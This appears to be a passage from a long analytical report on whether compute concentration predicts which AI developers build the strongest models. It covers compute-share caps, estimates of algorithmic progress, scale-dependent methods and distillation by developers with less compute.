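Compute is much worse at predicting the size of the gaps, even though the table uses a slope that favors it. A slope of 3.5, at the bottom of the plausible range, would shrink every expected gap by almost half and worsen the match for every developer except Anthropic in August 2026.

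Among the top three, the expected gaps are also smaller than the ordinary variation between models. Suppose the efficiency of leading developers' best models varies sixfold between the 10th and 90th percentiles. At a slope of 6.5, this is a spread of nearly 12 points, much larger than OpenAI's expected lead of 0.6 points over DeepMind or 2.5 over Anthropic. OpenAI would have a better model than DeepMind only 54% of the time, than Anthropic about 65% of the time, and than SpaceXAI about 85% of the time.

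Release dates add more noise. DeepMind's best score in August 2026 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. That model trailed the record by only 1.6 points when it came out, and most of the later gap opened because OpenAI released stronger models and DeepMind did not. Similarly, xAI's Grok 4 was 0.6 points below the record in July 2025, but five months later xAI had released nothing better and was 8 points behind.

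### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta is the clearest case of a developer with plenty of compute but weak models. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, compared with about 210,000 at Anthropic. The estimate for Meta is very uncertain, but Meta said it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models.

Meta's next major release, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.0 in April 2025, six weeks after Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8. The difference equals seven or eight months of progress. The company also trained a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s, but never released it.

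The compute available to Meta's lab roughly quadrupled during 2025, but its best score rose by only about 4 points, while the record rose by about 12. After a change of leadership and an expensive hiring campaign, Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. It scored 152.6, almost 20 points above Llama 4 Maverick and 6 points below the record. More compute alone did not make Meta's models better. It probably helped Meta catch up quickly once the lab had changed how it worked, although nobody outside the company can separate the effect of new staff from that of more chips.

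xAI's results show how badly compute can predict a comparison between two particular models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, which came out four weeks later. With 7.6 times the training compute, Grok 4 should have been 13 points ahead. It was 3 points behind. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative, but even if the figure for Grok 4 is four times too high, the model should still have led by about 4 points.

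xAI was nevertheless competitive with less compute than its main rivals. It had about half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024, and its best models have usually been between 4 and 9 points behind the leader since late 2025. Of the four developers in the table of gaps, SpaceXAI is the one whose actual gap stayed closest to the expected gap. It is also the one with by far the largest compute deficit, which is where a prediction based on compute should work best.

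### Why ownership predicts less than use

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ownership does not determine capability, since OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use but released 16 of the 18 record-setting models.

Google owns the most AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates its fleet at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total and almost three times as much as OpenAI uses. Google was 2 points behind OpenAI at the end of 2025, whereas the same formula would put it almost 7 points ahead. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic.

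Amazon's models are much weaker than one would expect from its compute holdings. In December 2024, its Nova Pro scored 123.9 and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7. Epoch AI describes Amazon's and Microsoft's model-building efforts as less mature than Google's and Meta's. Amazon and Microsoft have earned money from frontier AI mainly by renting chips to the leading developers.

Epoch AI notes that xAI was the only specialist AI developer that owned most of its compute. xAI has never held the top score. A cap on compute ownership would affect OpenAI and Anthropic only if it made cloud companies less willing or able to rent to them.

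### Research compute and customer compute

Even the compute a developer uses is an imperfect guide to its capability, because some of it is used to serve customers, not to develop new models. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it used about 900,000 H100-equivalents, half of its compute, for research and training. It used a higher share for research in 2024, when its fleet was much smaller.

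Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, but does not give an exact share. If the share was 60%, Anthropic had about 710,000 H100-equivalents for research, and OpenAI's advantage falls from 1.5 times to about 1.2 times. If it was two-thirds, the advantage falls to 1.1 times, which is worth less than a point. A developer with fewer customers can put a larger share of its chips into research, so shares of total compute probably overstate the differences in research compute.

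The evidence on Google DeepMind is indirect. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending almost $17 billion in 2025 in a category that consists mainly of shared AI research and development, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Google also pays less for each unit of compute, because it designs its own chips and does not pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind had about a million H100-equivalents for research. If so, DeepMind had at least as much research compute as OpenAI, and a chip shortage does not explain why it fell behind in 2026.

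Because developers split their compute between research and serving customers, a developer that lost 12% of its compute could take the whole loss from serving customers. It would lose revenue, and perhaps customers, but its work on new models could continue unchanged. A cap on total compute therefore limits research only if it is tight enough that the developer would rather slow its research than turn away more customers.

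### How success buys compute

Developers with better models attract more customers and investors, and use the revenue and investment to buy more compute. Some of the match between compute and capability must come from this effect.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the top score in June 2024, although Anthropic had only about 14% of the five developers' compute at the end of that year. During 2025 its revenue grew about tenfold and its compute grew almost sixfold, faster than at any of the other four. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

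Anthropic paid some of that money to a competitor, SpaceX. The Colossus 1 deal gave Anthropic about 280,000 H100-equivalents and also covers part of Colossus 2, for a total of $1.25 billion a month. In the first half of 2026, Amazon also added about 200,000 H100-equivalents at a site it built for Anthropic in Indiana. These two additions alone would bring Anthropic to about 1.7 million, roughly what OpenAI had in December 2025. SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million for itself in mid-2026, because SpaceX was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time. Anthropic had the stronger models and enough customers to pay for the chips that SpaceXAI could spare.

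The timing is also what one would expect if compute flows towards developers that are already doing well. Developers need months to turn new chips into a finished model, so if compute were simply driving capability, compute at the end of 2024 should predict capability scores at the end of 2025 at least as well as compute at the end of 2025 does. It predicts them less well. At the end of 2024 the order on compute was Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, and a year later none of the five held the same position on capability. This is weak evidence, because there are only five developers and the 2024 estimates put several of them almost level.

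Developers can get compute before they have good models as well as after, because they can pay for chips with money other than AI revenue. Meta and Google can use advertising revenue, which is how Meta's lab got four times as much compute in a year when its models were falling behind. OpenAI and Anthropic also raise money from investors, who back developers for their expected success as well as their past success.

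When a developer's compute grows after its models succeed, its lead can reinforce itself, because a better model brings in revenue to buy chips that help build the next one. A cap on compute share would interrupt this cycle by limiting the developer's chip purchases. The cycle is fairly weak on its own, however, because each doubling of compute adds only about 2.5 to 4.5 points. A developer that turned one successful model into twice the compute would gain two to four months on its rivals if they bought no more chips.

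The cycle could have a much larger effect on shares of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both have been adding chips faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two start with a combined 20% and grow a third faster than the world total each year. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If their shares were equal, each would pass a quarter of the world's compute after a little more than three years. A 25% cap on world share would restrict no developer today, but it would then start to restrict both.

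## Whether better algorithms favour the developers with most compute

A developer whose chips are capped can still improve its methods. Each year, better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If every developer saved the same proportion of compute, their relative positions would not change. But some methods save a larger proportion in large training runs than in small ones, which favours the developers with the most compute. A developer with few chips may also be unable to test its own ideas.

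### Estimates of the yearly saving

Published estimates of how fast better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance range from about threefold a year to about sixtyfold. The best-known low estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that the compute needed fell by about two-thirds each year between 2012 and 2023. They counted only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

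In the 2025 paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues estimated that a year of algorithmic progress was worth about a 6-fold increase in compute. They used the slope they had measured in Meta's Llama families to subtract the contribution of compute from the scores of leading models. The remainder rose by 0.297 units a year on their scale. A 2.7-fold increase in compute is worth 0.168 units, so the yearly gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result is sensitive to the slope, with the Llama 2 slope giving 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 slope giving 20.

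The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours international limits on AI training, gives the highest figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, its researcher fitted a line over time to the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average that uses the researcher's own weights for the different levels.

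Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. MIRI's figures cover 2023 to 2025 and include post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. They also describe catch-up, meaning how much compute a developer needs to repeat what a leader has already done. A follower can train on text that a stronger model wrote, and its recorded training compute usually leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model.

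Estimates of algorithmic progress that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares three estimates that all fall between 3x and 4x per year. Two are for the cost of training a model, and the third is for the cost of running one.

The apparent importance of better methods also depends on how difficult the target is. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this problem in studies of image recognition. An old method needs little extra compute to reach an easy target, so better methods look unimportant. It may need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, and better methods then seem to explain nearly all the progress.

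For a rough estimate, suppose that the leading models' training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year. If the slope is 6.5 points per e-fold increase in compute, compute accounts for 9.8 of those points, and the other 4.2 imply that efficiency only doubles each year. If the slope is 3.5, compute accounts for 5.3 points, and the rest imply a twelvefold yearly gain in efficiency. MIRI's upper figure, a 60-fold yearly gain, would require a slope of about 2.5, well below the plausible range, so it describes followers better than leaders.

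A researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 guessed that efficiency improves about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He warned that trends fitted to only a few models can give absurd results. By his figures, efficiency improved fivefold in the month between Grok 4 and GPT-5, which would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, over a year.

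These rates determine how long a compute advantage keeps rivals from reaching the leader's present capability. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach it once the available methods need only a tenth as much compute.

| Yearly saving | Time until a capability needs a tenth of the compute | Time until it needs a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
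| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

The times would be shorter for a rival that was also adding chips.

### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown described two effects of better methods in 2023. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach an existing level of capability. The performance effect is that the developers with the most compute can use the same methods to reach new levels first.

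Suppose a dangerous ability takes 100 units of compute with today's methods, and one developer has 50 units while another has 5. If methods improve threefold a year for both, the larger developer gets the ability after about 8 months and the smaller one after about 33. If methods improve sixteenfold a year, they get it after about 3 and 13 months. With faster progress, both developers get the ability sooner, but the period in which only the larger one has it shrinks from 25 months to 10.

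Leading developers rarely use better methods just to save money. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies put the savings into training smarter models, which is an example of the performance effect.

The access effect is a problem for governments that want to limit training compute. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that any legal threshold would have to fall as methods improved. Eventually a developer might train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

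Both effects occur even when the capability gap between two developers stays the same. In the example, the larger developer always leads by the capability gained from ten times as much compute. Better methods widen the gap if they save the larger developer proportionally more compute, or if that developer keeps them secret.

### Savings that grow with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace past compute savings to particular inventions. They measure an invention by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given level of error and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. Earlier studies generally treated f as a fixed number. Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with compute, so a method might cut compute 5-fold in a small run and 50-fold in a large one.

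They began with ablation experiments, which replace one part of a model at a time to see how much it contributes. Their starting point was a small Transformer. This is the design behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. No single part made as much as a twofold difference:

| Change | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Moving normalisation (a step that keeps a model's internal values in a stable range) | 1.87 times |
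| A better optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model during training) | 1.67 times |
| A newer way of representing word order | 1.44 times |
| A newer activation function (a formula applied to values inside the model) | 1.17 times |

The changes also saved less together than their individual savings implied, with four of them giving a 1.33-fold saving instead of the expected 3.55-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a modern model suit each other, so an older part performs worse in it than in the models of its own time.

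They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017, which processes text one token at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes and subtracted 1.9 from each model's error to exclude the part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining error followed the usual power law, in which a larger exponent means that extra compute removes more error. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for a Transformer with parts from around 2017, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The later improvements had therefore made Transformers somewhat more efficient at every size, while the change from LSTM to Transformer had made extra compute more useful.

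The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the remaining error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The ratio grew because the two models have different exponents. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 took about 27 times as much compute with the Transformer, but about 98 times as much with the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for notable models in 2023, and added estimates for other inventions. They compared the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply.

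| Source of the saving, compared with an LSTM | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Change from LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better split of compute between model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Improvements that save the same at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The top two rows are the scale-dependent improvements, which together make up 88% of the total. The second is a correction to Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice to put most extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers should increase model size and training text about equally. By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 operations, but about 18 at 10^24.

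The 88% may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the model for each token, give a constant 2-fold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the saving, but both found that it grows with compute.

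### What this is worth to a large developer

An algorithmic improvement that helps more at larger scale makes every existing compute advantage more valuable. A developer with twice its rival's compute would have 4.5% less remaining error than the rival if both used LSTMs, and 6.2% less if both used Transformers. This happens even when the Transformer is public, because the developer with more compute gains more from the same method.

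Developers with little compute have gained much less from a decade of new methods than developers with a lot of it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, new methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 in total, while better chips delivered about 32 times as much calculation over ten years. At the compute of notable 2023 models, new methods cut the compute needed by a factor in the thousands.

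Among today's leading developers the effect is smaller, because they already use Transformers and their compute differs by less than a factor of three. The slope of 6.5 ECI points comes from Transformer models, so it already includes the Transformer's advantage. Suppose another invention steepened that slope by about 39%, as the Transformer did to the LSTM's curve. A twofold compute lead would then be worth 6.2 points instead of 4.5, a difference of about six weeks at the recent rate of progress. A tenfold lead would be worth about 21 points instead of 15, a difference of about five months. An invention of that size would therefore separate the leaders from distant followers more than from each other.

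Because the savings from some algorithms grow with scale, a measured rate of algorithmic progress can also partly reflect growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at 2 times. The rise comes only from larger training runs, with no new ideas involved. A developer whose compute stopped growing would lose that part of its measured progress, even if it kept using the best published methods.

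### How far small experiments support the claim

The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 10^17 operations to train. The 2023 figures come from extending the curves to about 100,000 times as much compute, so small errors in the exponents become very large errors in the results. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while holding the measured results at 10^16 operations fixed, and the total saving ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the saving in each case, so the claim that they dominate is more reliable than any single estimate of the total saving.

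The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. Better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed its gap with the Transformer, which would reduce the benefit to large developers.

The 3,360-fold saving is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold saving that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found for the same period. Better training text could explain some of the difference, because the LSTM and Transformer experiments used the same text throughout. Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better text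 reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

Better training text may favour smaller developers. Patel and Han suggest that a large model can train on mediocre text without much harm, while a small model has little capacity to waste on it. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering training text helped at low compute and hurt at high compute. If this holds widely, part of the yearly saving shrinks as runs get larger, and the access effect is stronger than the LSTM experiments imply.

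Patel and Han's figure of 3.7 times may understate how much model designs help large developers. They argue that many of the most important design changes made large training runs possible by preventing instability or memory shortages. A developer that never trains at that size gains little from these changes, and experiments at 10^19 operations barely capture the benefit.

The experiments also don't cover reasoning models, and they measure performance by error in predicting text. Forethought expects that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models works better at scale, partly because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward its successes, but it found no conclusive evidence for this. The Epoch AI essay points out that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent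 designs. Its author believes both play a part.

### What it costs to find a better method

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop new methods. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations for every model the researchers trained, and recorded the speed of their hardware.

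The 36 innovations varied widely in the compute they required. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model across many chips, took almost no operations but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Nine of the innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many such methods do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can test them in a few steps without training a whole model.

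The number of operations used for the other innovations grew about 2.5 times a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1 times a year. Both grew faster than computation per dollar, which rises about 1.3 times a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half, as would a cap of eight H100s, the number a single server usually holds. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

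### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett's catalogue includes only the operations in the final papers. It leaves out failed trials that researchers never published, the larger-scale tests that later teams often do before anyone trusts a promising method with an expensive run, and the earlier research on which each paper built. All three omissions suggest that a cap would obstruct more research than his calculation implies.

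The catalogue omits innovations that closed developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not published. These developers work at the largest scales, so their methods may have taken more compute to find, in which case a cap would have blocked more of them. Unpublished methods are also the most likely to give one developer an advantage over another, since everybody can read the papers in the catalogue.

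Other features of the method make caps look more effective than they would be. Researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to save it, but under a cap they could train smaller models, stop failing experiments sooner or run the same hardware for longer. Barnett also omits post-training, which used less compute than pre-training when he wrote, so its innovations may have taken less compute to develop. The growing use of reinforcement learning may change that.

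Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable, but the half that a cap allowed could contain most of the benefit or very little of it. The Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with 72% of the total saving, was below both of Barnett's limits.

### Whether small tests can find the most valuable methods

Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago divided algorithmic innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at both small and large scales, and compute-dependent ones, which help only when compute is high and may do harm when it is low. A developer limited to small experiments could miss a compute-dependent innovation, or try it and reject it.

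Researchers tested several methods on a reduced version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Drawing on earlier research, they estimate that the Transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. On a log scale, however, a 3.5-fold saving would be about a quarter of the total when combined with a 50-fold saving from the Transformer.

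Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, is a clearer example of an innovation that small tests would miss. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem. It became useful as models grew. Small tests can also mislead researchers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended the wrong way to build large models, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments.

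The Transformer fits this pattern less well. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, it already needed almost 8 times less compute than an LSTM at around 10^15 operations. Its advantage grew with scale, so a small laboratory could have seen that it worked but would have needed far more compute to get the full benefit. The experiments in the original Transformer paper were still large for their time. They took about fifteen times as many operations as a typical 2017 training run, which used about 3 × 10^18 at the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues assume for notable models.

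Josephson's categories rely heavily on earlier publications. His team classed some methods as compute-dependent because they appeared only in large models, without testing each one across a range of sizes. He also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress. Davidson argues that researchers can often predict large-scale results from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that leading developers' experiments are small only compared with their final runs. They may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show whether a method improves with scale.

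Leading developers spend most of their research compute on something other than final training runs, as Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI showed. The Epoch AI essay gives one reason. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. A developer with enough compute to run more large tests can reject bad ideas before they spoil an expensive final run.

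This spending does not show how much compute discovery requires. Developers with a lot of compute will run experiments until the next one no longer seems worthwhile, and the last billion dollars may produce much less than the first. OpenAI's budget is therefore compatible with Barnett's catalogue. Finding a useful idea may take only a few chips, while choosing the best of hundreds of ideas for a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of chips.

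### What different caps would slow

Barnett's caps are much tighter than a cap on share would be. He projects that by 2028 the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and 10^24 operations if it involves real training. A cap of 25% of the compute that the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025 would have allowed each of them about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Even SpaceXAI, with 620,000, had enough for hundreds of projects of that size at once. Under a cap on share, a large developer would have to run fewer experiments but would still have enough compute for typical innovations.

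Forethought argues that if most compute savings from better algorithms depend on scale, a fixed limit on the size of a training run would weaken more slowly than a steady threefold saving each year implies, because developers under the limit could not use the methods that work best in larger runs. The access effect would still weaken the limit.

A cap on share has no such effect, because it lets each developer's compute grow along with everyone else's. The benefits of scale-dependent methods would keep growing, and the methods would become easier to find. Forethought gives the example that if nobody had discovered the Transformer, by 2026 even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

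## Distillation and copying by developers with less compute

A developer with few chips does not have to discover everything itself. It can train its model on the answers of a stronger rival's model, which is called distillation, or it can copy the rival's methods. Both save compute, but a saving narrows the gap between two developers only if it helps the one behind more than the one in front. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses this condition to judge whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. In terms of effective compute,

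gap afterwards = gap before × (leader's saving / follower's saving)

A new method that cuts compute needs fivefold leaves a tenfold gap in effective compute unchanged if both developers use it, but narrows the gap to twofold if only the follower does.

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined.

### How distillation works

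The follower collects questions, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and keeps the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out. It discards answers that fail a check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running a piece of code to see whether it works. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers token by token.

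In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, compiled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

A teacher can also write problems for the student or grade its attempts. Both help with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rival developers using its model Claude in these ways.

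Distillation originally meant something narrower. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the original technique trained the student on all of these probabilities. Suppose a teacher continues "the price" with "rose" 60% of the time, "climbed" 30% and "grew" 10%. A student that sees the probabilities learns about all three words at once, while a student that sees only the finished text learns about whichever word the teacher happened to write. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's, the error that training reduces at each step is

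original distillation: −Σ p × ln q, summed over all tokens

training on text: −ln q, for the token that the teacher wrote

Averaged over many samples of unfiltered text, training on a model's text is equivalent to training on its output probabilities. A developer that sees only the text can therefore learn the same things, but it needs more examples. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only text, so rivals generally have to work from that.

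### DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models

In the best-documented case of distillation, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its own reasoning model, R1. The model, released in January 2025, performed about as well as o1 on mathematics. DeepSeek then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced. Epoch AI estimates that the examples averaged about 5,000 tokens, for a total of about 4 billion.

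The table gives scores for the teacher and four students. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, MATH is a larger set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of science questions for people with doctorates. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
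| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student has about a fifth of R1's active parameters. It scores 95% as high as R1 on MATH, but only about 70% as high on AIME and GPQA. The smallest student still does well on MATH, but on GPQA it loses most of R1's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. The 2.9-point difference between the 32B and 14B models on AIME means little, because it is less than one of the 30 problems in the 2024 competition.

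DeepSeek also tried to teach a 32B Qwen model to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's examples, but distillation worked much better at that size. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, reports that the model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model.

Copying also took little compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on one pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24, about 5,000 times as many. One server with eight H100s, running at 30% of its peak speed, could train the student in about four days.

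This leaves out the much larger amount of compute Alibaba had already used to pre-train the Qwen models. Distillation let DeepSeek avoid most of the compute needed to teach them to reason, but someone still had to produce a good base model. A follower can download one if another developer has published it.

Accounts differ on what data DeepSeek used for the transfer. Epoch AI states that DeepSeek used R1's full probabilities, which an outside developer could not have obtained. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning on examples, which fits the figure of 800,000 samples better. If that is right, a rival that collected as many answers from a commercial service could have achieved something similar.

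### How much compute distillation saves

The amount of compute that distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Compared with ordinary Qwen models, the distilled ones needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given GPQA score, and hundreds or thousands of times less to reach a given MATH score. A developer that wants to catch up in one skill can therefore gain far more from distillation than one that wants a model as broadly capable as the leader's.

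Epoch AI looked for evidence on broader ability and found only rough indications. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones, may have several times fewer parameters, judging by their speed. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does considerably worse on some benchmarks.

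Olmo 3 needed less training text and the mini models needed fewer parameters, but neither saving is easy to convert into operations. The mini models were also made by a company with full access to the teacher model. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold.

If "several" means three to five, a tenfold gap would shrink to between twofold and a little over threefold. At a slope of 6.5 ECI points, the follower's expected deficit would fall from 15 points to between 4.5 and 8, or from about a year to between four and seven months. At a slope of 4, it would fall from eight months to between two and four. This assumes that distillation does nothing for the leader. Leaders distil their own models, mainly to make cheaper versions for customers, but they have no stronger outside model to learn from.

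### What distillation leaves out

Distilled models lose breadth when they are much smaller than their teachers. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it on all tasks. OpenAI's mini models are noticeably weak on tasks that require recalling many facts, which apparently take up more parameters than reasoning habits do.

Distilled models may also look better than they are, because a developer can choose the questions it sends to the teacher with particular benchmarks in mind. In an April 2026 memo, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios warned that foreign developers could release products that seem comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If that happens often, a follower's ECI score overstates how much distillation has helped it.

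Reinforcement learning also remains necessary. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argues that a model needs large amounts of its own trial and error to reason well in many kinds of environment. Results from the distilled Qwen models support this. Several groups continued training them with reinforcement learning, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects the results. The best AIME score rose from 28.9% to 43.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 55.5% to 69.8% at 7 billion, and from 72.6% to 79.7% at 32 billion, just short of R1's 79.8%. These groups trained for mathematics, so the scores do not show that the distilled models caught up with R1 in other areas.

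More reinforcement learning might take a student model past its teacher, but once the student has learned what the teacher knows, any further progress comes from its developer's own experiments and compute. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

### Copying methods

Methods spread between developers when researchers publish papers, talk to each other or change employers, without anyone querying a model. Outsiders can also infer methods from a company's announcements. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough, because a developer will put far more effort into an approach that has already worked for somebody else. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, a barrier that other runners soon broke after the first runner did.

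Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, far outperformed its competitors at CASP14, a blind test held in 2020. Outsiders knew the general design, which used attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, to go directly from the sequences of related proteins to a structure, but they did not know the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. A small academic team still built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, and published it on the same day that DeepMind published its full method.

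RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold had an average score of 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 had 90.2%, where 100% is a perfect match with the real structure. RoseTTAFold was about twice as far from perfect. Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much compute, 1.4 × 10^21 operations compared with 3 × 10^21, and guesses that AlphaFold 2 would still have been more efficient at equal compute.

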